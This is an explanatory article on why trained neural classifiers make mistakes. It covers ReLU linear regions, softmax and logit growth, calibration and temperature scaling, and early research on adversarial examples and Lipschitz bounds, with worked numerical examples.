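# Why trained neural classifiers make mistakes: the non-linear mapping from input to probability

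## How a neural classifier turns an input into a probability

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph, it might return 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog". A programmer chooses only the general form of a mathematical function, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside it (the weights) until its outputs fit a collection of examples with known answers. After that the weights stay fixed, and the classifier is a function from inputs to probabilities.

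These functions classify most ordinary inputs correctly but make some surprising mistakes. A change to a photograph too small to see can switch the label from one animal to another, and an image of random noise can get a confident label. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the function bends too sharply between training examples, while others think it is too close to linear. They also disagree about whether better training could remove the errors. The dispute is largely about the function's shape, so it helps to understand first where that shape comes from.

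### From pixels to logits

A computer represents a picture as a list of whole numbers between 0 and 255. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, uses pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called the input space. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space. Researchers usually rescale the coordinates to run from 0 to 1.

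Training examples occupy almost none of this space. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The function still has a value at every point.

The simplest classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying every coordinate by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant, the bias. Li and colleagues give the example of a picture with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 + 1.1 = −96.8. "Ship" gets 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which is the sum before adding the bias of −1.2). "Dog" gets 437.9, the highest score, so the classifier picks it. If the weights of all classes are stacked in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, the scores for an input x are Wx + b.

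In a linear classifier, raising one pixel by a given amount changes the scores by the same amount, whatever the rest of the picture shows. That is too rigid for many tasks. For example, if one class fills the top-right and bottom-left quarters of a plane and the other fills the remaining two, no linear classifier can separate them.

A neural network gets round the limit by stacking several such steps and putting a bend after each. Every unit, or neuron, in the first layer computes its own weighted sum plus bias and passes the result through an activation function. The commonest choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

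ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

Positive numbers go through unchanged and negative ones become zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a network with L hidden layers (the layers between input and output), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the calculation essentially as follows, starting from g₀ = x:

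fₖ = Wₖ gₖ₋₁ + bₖ and gₖ = ReLU(fₖ), for k = 1, …, L

s = W₍L+1₎ g_L + b₍L+1₎

The last step has no ReLU. It produces one raw score s per class, called a logit, which can be negative or arbitrarily large.

Without non-linear activation functions, extra layers would not let the network represent any new functions. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is also a matrix times x plus a constant. A function of this form is called affine. Petersen and Zech (2025) note in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that a network with an affine activation function can represent only affine functions.

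### From logits to probabilities

Softmax is the formula that turns the K logits into K positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Slides from Stanford CS231n (2025) include an example of softmax applied to a picture of a cat. The logits are 3.2 for cat and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. Exponentiating them gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The network therefore misclassifies the cat, and its confidence, which is the largest class probability, is 0.87.

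Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities where they were. Doubling all three is another matter, since that doubles the gaps: the order of the classes stays the same but confidence goes from 0.87 to 0.98. A network can therefore become more confident just because its logits are larger, with no change in any answer. With two classes, A and B, the formula reduces to

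P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit of B minus the logit of A.

At z = 0 both classes get 50%, at z = 3 class B gets 95%, and at z = −3 it gets 5%. The formula always produces two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, as probabilities must. Their calibration, such as whether answers given at 95% are right 95% of the time, depends on training.

### How the weights cut up input space

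A unit in the first layer switches between zero and a positive output where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero. The inputs where that happens form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line in a plane. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* builds on this picture, which leads to the old problem of counting how many pieces n hyperplanes split a space into.

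Two lines divide a plane into at most four pieces, and three lines divide it into at most seven. These limits apply to a single layer in which each unit divides the plane with one line. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) shows that deep networks can make many more pieces with the same number of units.

Later layers divide the input space differently because their inputs have already passed through a ReLU. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with a small example that has two inputs. Three first-layer units cut the plane into seven regions. The switching line of a single second-layer unit is straight inside each region and bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line. It splits six of the seven regions in two, making thirteen in total. A similar drawing in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions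 of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows four regions after the first layer and 20 after the later layers.

Inside any one piece, every hidden unit is either on throughout or off throughout. A unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged, and a unit that is off contributes nothing, so no bend remains and the layers collapse into one linear step after all. Hein and colleagues give the result explicitly. Let Σₖ be a grid of numbers with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit of layer k that is on, and 0 everywhere else. Then throughout the piece the logits are

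s = Vx + a, with V = W₍L+1₎ Σ_L W_L … Σ₁ W₁

and a constant a that the weights and biases determine in the same way. V holds the slopes, that is, how fast each logit changes with each pixel. The weights thus do two jobs at once: they place the cuts, and they set the slopes between the cuts. Training that changes a weight to correct one example will in general move some walls and tilt the function in many regions, including regions that contain no example.

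A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the logits are affine. Usually each region matches a single on/off pattern of the hidden units, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes regions this way. Occasionally two neighbouring patterns give the same affine function, and the 2017 paper then counts them as one region. The boundaries between regions are flat, and the function is continuous across them but changes slope. Gaines and Bi proved that, however large the network, the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the number of input coordinates, which is 6,144 for CIFAR-10 pictures. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

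This also holds for the convolutional and residual networks usually used for images, as long as their non-linearity comes from ReLU and similar piecewise-linear functions. Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble ReLU with a rounded corner, don't have exact linear regions.

### Boundaries, perturbations and unfamiliar inputs

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, and the predicted class changes when an input crosses it. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so it does not affect where the boundary lies. Within a linear region, the boundary between two classes is flat, and it can bend only where it passes from one region to another.

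An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it, even though its true class is the same. Petersen and Zech define this formally by assuming a ground-truth classifier, which represents how a human would label each input and has an extra label for inputs that show nothing relevant. A point x′ is an adversarial example to x if it lies within a chosen distance δ of x, both points have the same true class, that class is not the extra label, and the network classifies x correctly but x′ incorrectly.

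The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance. Perturbation size usually means either the largest change to any coordinate (L-infinity) or the straight-line distance (L2). Suppose all 3,072 coordinates of a picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by 0.01. The L-infinity size is 0.01 and the L2 size is 0.55. Changing only one coordinate by 0.55 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size 55 times larger. Neither measure matches well how different two pictures look to people. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all equally far from the original in pixel distance. A limit on perturbation size is therefore a good proxy for "looks the same" only when the limit is small.

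For two classes, the slope gives a quick estimate of how small a successful perturbation can be. If the logit difference at x is z, the nearest point where it reaches zero is at an L2 distance of |z| divided by the length of the slope vector, provided that the linear region extends that far. The boundary can therefore be close because the slope is steep or because the logit difference is small. Petersen and Zech prove that if the region is large enough and the true class does not change within that distance of x, a step just past the boundary produces an adversarial example without leaving the region.

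An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything from the source of the training data. Hein and colleagues, for instance, trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. Softmax always divides a total probability of one among the ten digits, so the best possible output for a picture of a shoe is an equal probability for each digit.

### A network with one input

A network small enough to check with pencil and paper can show both kinds of failure. It has a single input x, two classes, A and B, and four hidden ReLU units. Its weights are hand-picked, not the product of training. The logit of B minus the logit of A is

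z = −3 + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 24·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 48·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 24·ReLU(x − 0.75)

Suppose there are four training points, with x = 0 and x = 1 in class A and x = 3 and x = 4 in class B. Suppose also that every point between 0 and 1 truly belongs to A.

At x = 0, all four units are off and z = −3. At x = 1, the last three terms are 18, −24 and 6, which sum to 0, so z is again −3. At x = 3, z = −3 + 4 + 66 − 120 + 54 = 1, and at x = 4, z = −3 + 6 + 90 − 168 + 78 = 3. The network classifies all four inputs correctly.

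| x | Status | z | Probability of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | training point, class A | −3 | 4.7% | A |
| 0.5 | between two A examples | 3 | 95.3% | B |
| 1 | training point, class A | −3 | 4.7% | A |
| 3 | training point, class B | 1 | 73.1% | B |
| 4 | training point, class B | 3 | 95.3% | B |
| 10 | far beyond the examples | 15 | 99.99997% | B |

The network classifies the point halfway between the two A examples as B, with confidence as high as at any training point. Its units switch on at x = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gives five linear regions with slopes 0, 24, −24, 0 and 2. Between 0.25 and 0.5 only one unit is on, and z rises at 24 per unit of x. At 0.5 the next unit adds −48 to the slope, so z falls at the same rate. Between x = 0.375 and x = 0.625, z is above zero and the network wrongly predicts B. The decision boundary consists of the two ends of that interval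 and the sensible crossing at x = 2.5.

The interval also provides adversarial examples. At x = 0.3, z is −1.8 and the network correctly classifies the input as A with 86% confidence. The boundary is only 1.8/24 = 0.075 away, so moving the input by 0.1, to 0.4, changes the classification to B, with 65% confidence.

Deleting the last three terms leaves z = −3 + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which has no error between 0 and 1 and has the same value as before at each of the four training points. The three deleted terms add up to a triangular bump of height 6 between 0.25 and 0.75 and are zero in total everywhere else. Training measures progress with a loss, a number computed from the outputs at the training points (usually cross-entropy), so the two networks have identical losses. The height of the bump doesn't affect the loss either. Multiplying the three terms by 100 makes the network almost certain of B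 at x = 0.5 but leaves the training loss unchanged.

A single test example at 0.5 would reveal the fault. Ten test points placed at random between 0 and 1 would all miss the wrong interval only about 6% of the time. Random testing becomes much less effective as dimensions are added. With 3,072 dimensions, a wrong region a quarter as wide as the input space in each dimension would fill so little of the space that no random sample would ever land in it.

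The other failure is overconfidence at x = 10. Beyond x = 1 the logit difference is 2x − 5, so each further unit of x multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 7.4. B may well be the right answer at x = 10, but the nearest example is at x = 4, and nothing in the data justifies so much more confidence at 10 than at 4. Hein and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for ReLU networks. On the other side the slope is zero, so confidence in A stays at 95% however far x goes.

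Tents like the one at 0.5 are easy to build. Petersen and Zech make one on the interval from 0 to 1 with two units, as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), then feed its output into a copy of itself. Two copies in a row give two peaks, three give four, and n copies give 2^(n − 1), while the size of the network grows only in proportion to n. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the general mechanism. A deep network can map many different parts of its input space to the same intermediate output, so whatever the later layers compute is repeated on all of them.

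A network that could have that many peaks may not have them. Petersen and Zech compare two networks with random weights and two inputs. One has two hidden layers of ten units each and 114 linear regions. The other has five hidden layers of five units each and 110 regions, so the extra depth did not increase the number. But neither network was trained, and nor was the one-input network above. That one-input network shows that a mapping can be right at every training point and confidently wrong between two of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such regions, and the rival explanations of classifier error differ on this.

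## How training fits the mapping, and why ordinary mistakes are often confident

The four-unit network above had hand-picked weights. In practice training sets the weights through many small changes, most of which lower the loss. For a single example, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. The cat picture from the Stanford slides, whose logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gave "cat" only 13%, has a loss of 2.04.

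### Gradient descent on the weights

Gradient descent computes how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation starts at the logits, where the slope is the predicted probability minus the target probability (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*). For the cat picture, the slope is 0.13 − 1 = −0.87 for "cat", 0.87 for the class that wrongly came first, and almost zero for the third. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to work back through the layers from these slopes to the slope for each weight.

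Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer outputs 2 for this picture. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight from that unit to the cat logit is −0.87 × 2 = −1.74. With a step size of 0.1, this weight rises by 0.174, and the unit's weight to the wrong class's logit falls by the same amount. These two changes alone raise the probability of "cat" from 13% to 23%. Training repeats this kind of step many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at once.

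The quantity being minimised is the average loss over the training points, so errors anywhere else cost nothing, as with the bump in the four-unit network. (Adversarial training, a later topic, adds perturbed inputs to the average.)

In theory, the loss also favours accurate probabilities, because its average over everything the data source could produce is lowest only when the network's outputs equal the true probability of each class given the input. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall this standard result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. However, the guarantee needs unlimited data, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In a real training set, most pictures appear once, with one label, and the loss on such a picture is lowest when the network gives that label 100% probability, however ambiguous the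 picture is.

### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, let m be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the other. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Barron and colleagues use the same formula for any number of classes, with m as the right class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. The loss always decreases as m increases, but it doesn't reach zero for any finite m.

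Once every training point is on the correct side of the decision boundary, an easy way to lower the loss further is to multiply all the logits by the same number greater than 1. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer, for example, doubles the logits. The table shows the effect of this scaling on the four-unit network, which was right at all four of its training points but wrong at x = 0.5.

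| Logits multiplied by | Logit gap at x = 0 | Confidence at x = 0 (right) | Confidence at x = 0.5 (wrong) | Average training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.115 |
| 2 | 6 | 99.75% | 99.75% | 0.034 |
| 4 | 12 | 99.9994% | 99.9994% | 0.0045 |

The loss falls by a factor of 25 from the first row to the last. The decision boundary does not move, so accuracy is the same on any set of inputs. By the last row, the classifier gives its wrong answer at x = 0.5 as high a probability as its correct answers.

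Real training does something close to this. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their updates lined up strongly with the direction that only scales up the logits. The logits stopped growing only when rounding errors made the loss exactly zero.

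The gap m keeps growing even though the slope of the loss shrinks quickly, from 0.047 at a gap of 3 to 0.000006 at 12. This is partly because the popular training algorithm Adam divides each slope by a running average of its recent size, so it keeps taking full steps when the slopes are tiny. Barron and colleagues corrected the rounding problem and trained a small network on addition modulo 31. The gap kept growing without weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, but levelled off near 18 with it. Their formula predicts this value from a small constant in Adam that prevents division by zero.

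These are toy tasks, but image classifiers reach similar gaps. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) measured the gap between the top two logits on evaluation images. The median was 14.4 on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on Tiny-ImageNet and 5.5 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the median confidence was above 99.999%.

Common practices such as weight decay and early stopping limit how large the logits grow. Label smoothing also limits them, by changing the targets. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 95% for the labelled class and 5% for the other. The loss is then lowest when the labelled class's logit is 2.94 above the other, and a larger gap raises the loss.

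### Where ordinary errors come from

Large logits make mistakes confident but don't cause them. We can separate the causes of mistakes by imagining a perfect mapping that outputs the true probability of each class for every input.

A perfect mapping would still make errors where classes overlap. A 32 × 32 pixel picture can be so blurred that it could show either a cat or a dog, and no function of its pixels can determine which. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show an example from CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 pictures that many people labelled, where the votes split between cat, dog and bird. They treat such disagreement as part of the task, and it also occurs with text and with skin images that dermatologists read differently. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show dogs and 30% show cats, the best possible answer is "dog"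 with 70% confidence, and it is wrong 30% of the time.

Wrong labels in the test set make correct answers count as errors, so if 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect mapping will score about 99%. In the training set, wrong labels distort the mapping itself. If the network classifies a mislabelled picture correctly with a gap of 12, the loss on that picture is 12, as much as the total loss on 247 correctly labelled pictures with a gap of 3. Gradient descent therefore pushes the mapping strongly towards giving the wrong label in a region around that one picture.

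Classifiers also make mistakes because they have too few training examples. One dataset used by Guo and colleagues has 200 bird species and about 30 training pictures of each. Many functions fit the 30 pictures of a species but give different answers for new ones, and the training loss gives no basis for choosing between them. Whether gradient descent tends to choose a fragile one is disputed. More data would remove many of these errors.

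The last cause is a boundary bent to fit accidents of the sample, which is classic overfitting. Take the pictures of which 70% show dogs and 30% show cats, and suppose the training set has ten, seven labelled "dog" and three "cat". Giving all ten a 70% chance of being a dog gives an average loss of 0.61. A flexible network can get a much lower training loss by putting the three cats in small regions of their own. But nothing about those regions is typical of cats. Suppose 30% of new pictures of this kind fall in them, whether they show dogs or cats. The network then labels 30% of the dogs "cat" and 70% of the cats "dog", so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. A perfect mapping would still get 30% wrong because the classes overlap, so bending the boundary added 12 percentage points.

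In this case, larger logits increase the average loss on new pictures without changing the error rate. The loss is about 2.5 at a gap of 6 and about 5 at a gap of 12, but the error rate is 42% at both. Guo and colleagues saw a similar rise in loss in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its loss on test pictures rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Real training moves the boundary as well as scaling the logits, and here it made the network's answers more accurate even as its probabilities got worse.

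### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far a classifier is from being calibrated is the expected calibration error. It sorts test answers into groups (bins) by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures as follows.

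| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 54 | 90% | 8 points |
| 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 10 | 55% | 6 | 60% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.3 points, or 0.083. The classifier is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third, and both add to the error.

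A classifier with a low calibration error can still be inaccurate. One that guesses between two equally common classes and always reports 50% has a calibration error of zero. The measure also depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, and small bins add error by chance. Minderer and colleagues found that the error added by chance depends on accuracy, and that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. Small differences in calibration error between studies that use different bins therefore mean little.

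### From overconfident to underconfident image classifiers

In 2005, neural networks were considered well calibrated, at least on tasks with two classes. Guo and colleagues later found that the leading networks of their day were poorly calibrated. They trained networks on six image collections and several text collections and measured calibration error with 15 bins. Most values fell between 4% and 10%. The highest was 16.53%, for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an error of only 4.85% on the same images, though it was less accurate. Text classifiers were also miscalibrated, with an error of 8.02% on a collection of news articles. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did those with less weight decay, which fits the account of growing logits. Guo and colleagues did not design the experiments to prove a cause, and they do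 not claim one.

Four years later, the trend no longer held. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on altered versions of it. The newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated. Among Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, a small model had a calibration error of 0.010 and an error rate of 19.4%, while a larger one had a calibration error of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%. The amount of training data didn't explain the improvement, since increasing the number of pictures in the first round of training from 1.3 million to 300 million left the calibration of one older design almost unchanged. They point to the design of the networks instead.

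By 2025, some image classifiers were underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six models on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, its example of a recent design, classified 86.2% of images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt's error reflected underconfidence, whereas an error that size would once have meant overconfidence. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. The study didn't isolate the cause, but modern training recipes are a plausible one, since Minderer and colleagues had already found that label smoothing makes models underconfident.

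The change does not extend to all classifiers in use. In the same study, the pattern was different on four collections of medical images, where convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers. Researchers also still train older designs in the older way, and these networks still make very confident mistakes. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 56-layer network that misclassified a CIFAR-100 picture with 99.8% confidence and ranked the true class 27th.

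Confidence is still useful for finding errors despite such cases. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared it with a check that applies six mild changes to each picture, such as a small rotation or a blur, and records whether the answer stays the same. Over 201 evaluations, confidence was on average better at telling right answers from wrong ones on unaltered pictures in every family of models. The check also needed 8 to 15 times the computation for one group of networks.

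The recent evidence for language models is less precise. A model that predicts the next word is a classifier with the vocabulary as its classes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) summarises earlier work as finding such models fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, both on the next word and answers to questions. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, tends to worsen calibration, as does having the model reason step by step. This is roughly what cross-entropy theory would predict, since reinforcement learning replaces the loss that favours calibrated probabilities. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that take both images and text stated nearly 100% confidence in objects that were not in the picture. But the confidence a model states in words is not its softmax probability,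 and one can be badly calibrated when the other is not.

### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for badly scaled confidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended after comparing it with several more complicated methods. It does not change the trained network's weights. The user runs the network on labelled examples that it did not train on, then uses a simple search to find a single positive number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those examples when all the logits are divided by it. From then on, the classifier divides its logits by T before applying softmax.

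With T = 2, the cat picture's logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 1.6, 2.55 and −0.85. The probabilities change from 13%, 87% and 0% to 27%, 70% and 2%. The network is less confident but still picks the wrong class, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order and softmax preserves that order. A T below 1 would raise confidence, which would help correct an underconfident model. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the chosen class, apart from adjustments that have no effect on the probabilities.

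Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which mixes the logits using thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out examples and raised the error to 25.49%. In the 2025 measurements, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's error from 0.094 to 0.016. Most of the average miscalibration in these networks therefore came from the overall scale of the logits, as would happen if the logits had grown too large.

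The method shares a weakness with the loss it uses. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the search pushes confidence towards 100%. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 when the held-out set is small, though that would also prevent the method from correcting an underconfident model.

Temperature scaling can also fail when classes overlap, because held-out sets usually record only the majority label. Tao and colleagues built an artificial problem with three clusters of points and split the middle cluster's labels 70 to 30. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true proportions. On CIFAR-10H, fitting a 50-layer network to majority labels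 gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting it to the full spread of human votes gave 3.18. The temperature fitted to majority labels was therefore too low, and left the network overconfident relative to the human votes.

Changing the temperature also cannot move a decision boundary. In the example of the ambiguous dogs and cats, the overfitted network was right on 58% of new pictures. At a gap of 6 its confidence is 99.75%, and a temperature of 18.6 would lower that to a well-calibrated 58%. The perfect mapping is right on 70%, and the network would need different weights to match it.

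## The view that non-linearity creates small regions of error near the data

The hand-built network with four hidden units classified all its training points correctly but gave wrong answers with high confidence in an interval between two of them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) proposed that trained image classifiers have small regions of error close to almost every picture. It introduced the term "adversarial example" and gave the first explanation of the phenomenon. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues had independently found the same weakness while studying security.

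### The pocket account

Two photographs of a car from different angles can be far apart in pixel distance, yet a good classifier labels both "car" even if it trained on nothing close to the second. Some researchers had argued that a deep stack of non-linear layers makes this possible by letting the network assign sensible probabilities in parts of input space that hold no training examples. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this argument assumes the network is also right on inputs very close to each training example.

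"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes the misclassified pictures as lying in low-probability "pockets", which a directed search can find but random sampling around a picture almost never hits. Such pockets would explain how a network could do well on a test set and still have errors next to nearly every test picture. The paper compares them to the rational numbers, which have zero probability of turning up in a random draw but lie arbitrarily close to every real number.

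Szegedy and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation, and wrote that they did not deeply understand how often such inputs occur. Later writers were firmer, and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a 2020 survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, lists it as the "high non-linearity hypothesis".

### Searching for the smallest change

For a picture x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a sum instead:

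c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

The first term favours a small change and the second favours the label l. The method resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The researchers searched over the constant c for a solution that the network labelled l. The search is approximate, so a smaller change may exist.

Most of their measurements use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels each. They report distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which is the L2 distance divided by 28. The table gives the average distortion at which each classifier got every training image wrong, and compares it with random noise of size 0.1. The sigmoid networks use a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU.

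| Classifier | Test error | Distortion that fools it every time | Training error, unaltered images | Error with random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 0% |
| Sigmoid, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 10% | 10.1% |
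| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 21.2% | 18.3% |

The smaller sigmoid network went from perfect accuracy to zero under a distortion of 0.058, while random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors. The distortions that made AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, misclassify photographs were even smaller. They averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or less than two steps on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. The altered pictures shown in the paper look unchanged, but AlexNet classified them all as "ostrich".

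### The same images fool other networks

If the pockets were accidents of one network's weights, another network should have its pockets elsewhere. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half. They then altered test images to fool one of the two networks trained on the first half.

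| Images shown | Other network, same training half | Network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% wrong | 2.1% wrong |
| Altered just enough to fool the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled one network had only a weak effect on a network trained on different data. When enlarged, they caused about 16 times as many errors as random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to one model or one training sample. The pocket account doesn't explain why separately trained networks share errors, a question that explanations based on learned features address.

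Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea of pockets. Images altered to fool the linear classifier with stronger weight decay, at a distortion of 0.1, also fooled the smaller sigmoid network 35.9% of the time, while random noise of that size never did. A linear classifier has no pockets, so at least some of the sigmoid network's errors lie in directions that a linear model can find.

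### How far a small change can grow

Szegedy and colleagues also looked to the weights for the source of the instability. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. For a layer without its activation function, L is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so it doesn't increase this limit. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

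A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits shows how this works. The first layer triples the first input and leaves the second alone, so its constant is 3. After the ReLU, the second layer leaves the first unit's output alone and quadruples the second's, so its constant is 4:

s₁ = ReLU(3x₁) and s₂ = 4 × ReLU(x₂)

The product bound is 3 × 4 = 12, but no change to the input grows twelvefold because the two layers stretch different directions. A change to the first input grows at most threefold and a change to the second at most fourfold, and the true constant is 4.

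With a bound on L, the logits at a single input are enough to guarantee that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Brau and colleagues give the formula. For L2 distance, the predicted class cannot change within

(gap between the top two logits) / (√2 × L)

The √2 is there because both logits can move towards each other at once. At the input (2, 0.5) the logits are 6 and 2, so the gap is 4. The product bound of 12 guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within a distance of 0.24, and the true constant of 4 extends that distance to 0.71. The decision boundary is 0.8 away.

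For deep networks the product is much looser. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet's eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and multiply to about 790,000. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that the product is too large because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case with random directions, each activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π, so a network with five linear layers, and four activation layers between them, has a product nearly 100 times too large. A finer method cut their own bound for AlexNet by a factor of more than six. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers, so no fast general method is likely to exist. The simple product is still arguably the most popular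 bound for large networks, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a small bound on the Lipschitz constant L rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. Even the exact constant would be a poor explanation, because doubling all the logits doubles L without moving the decision boundary. L therefore means little unless it is compared with the logit gap. It also describes the whole function rather than the area around a given picture, an objection raised in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. In the four-unit network, for example, the logit difference has a Lipschitz constant of 24 because of the bump between 0.25 and 0.75, but its slope around the training point at x = 3 is only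 2.

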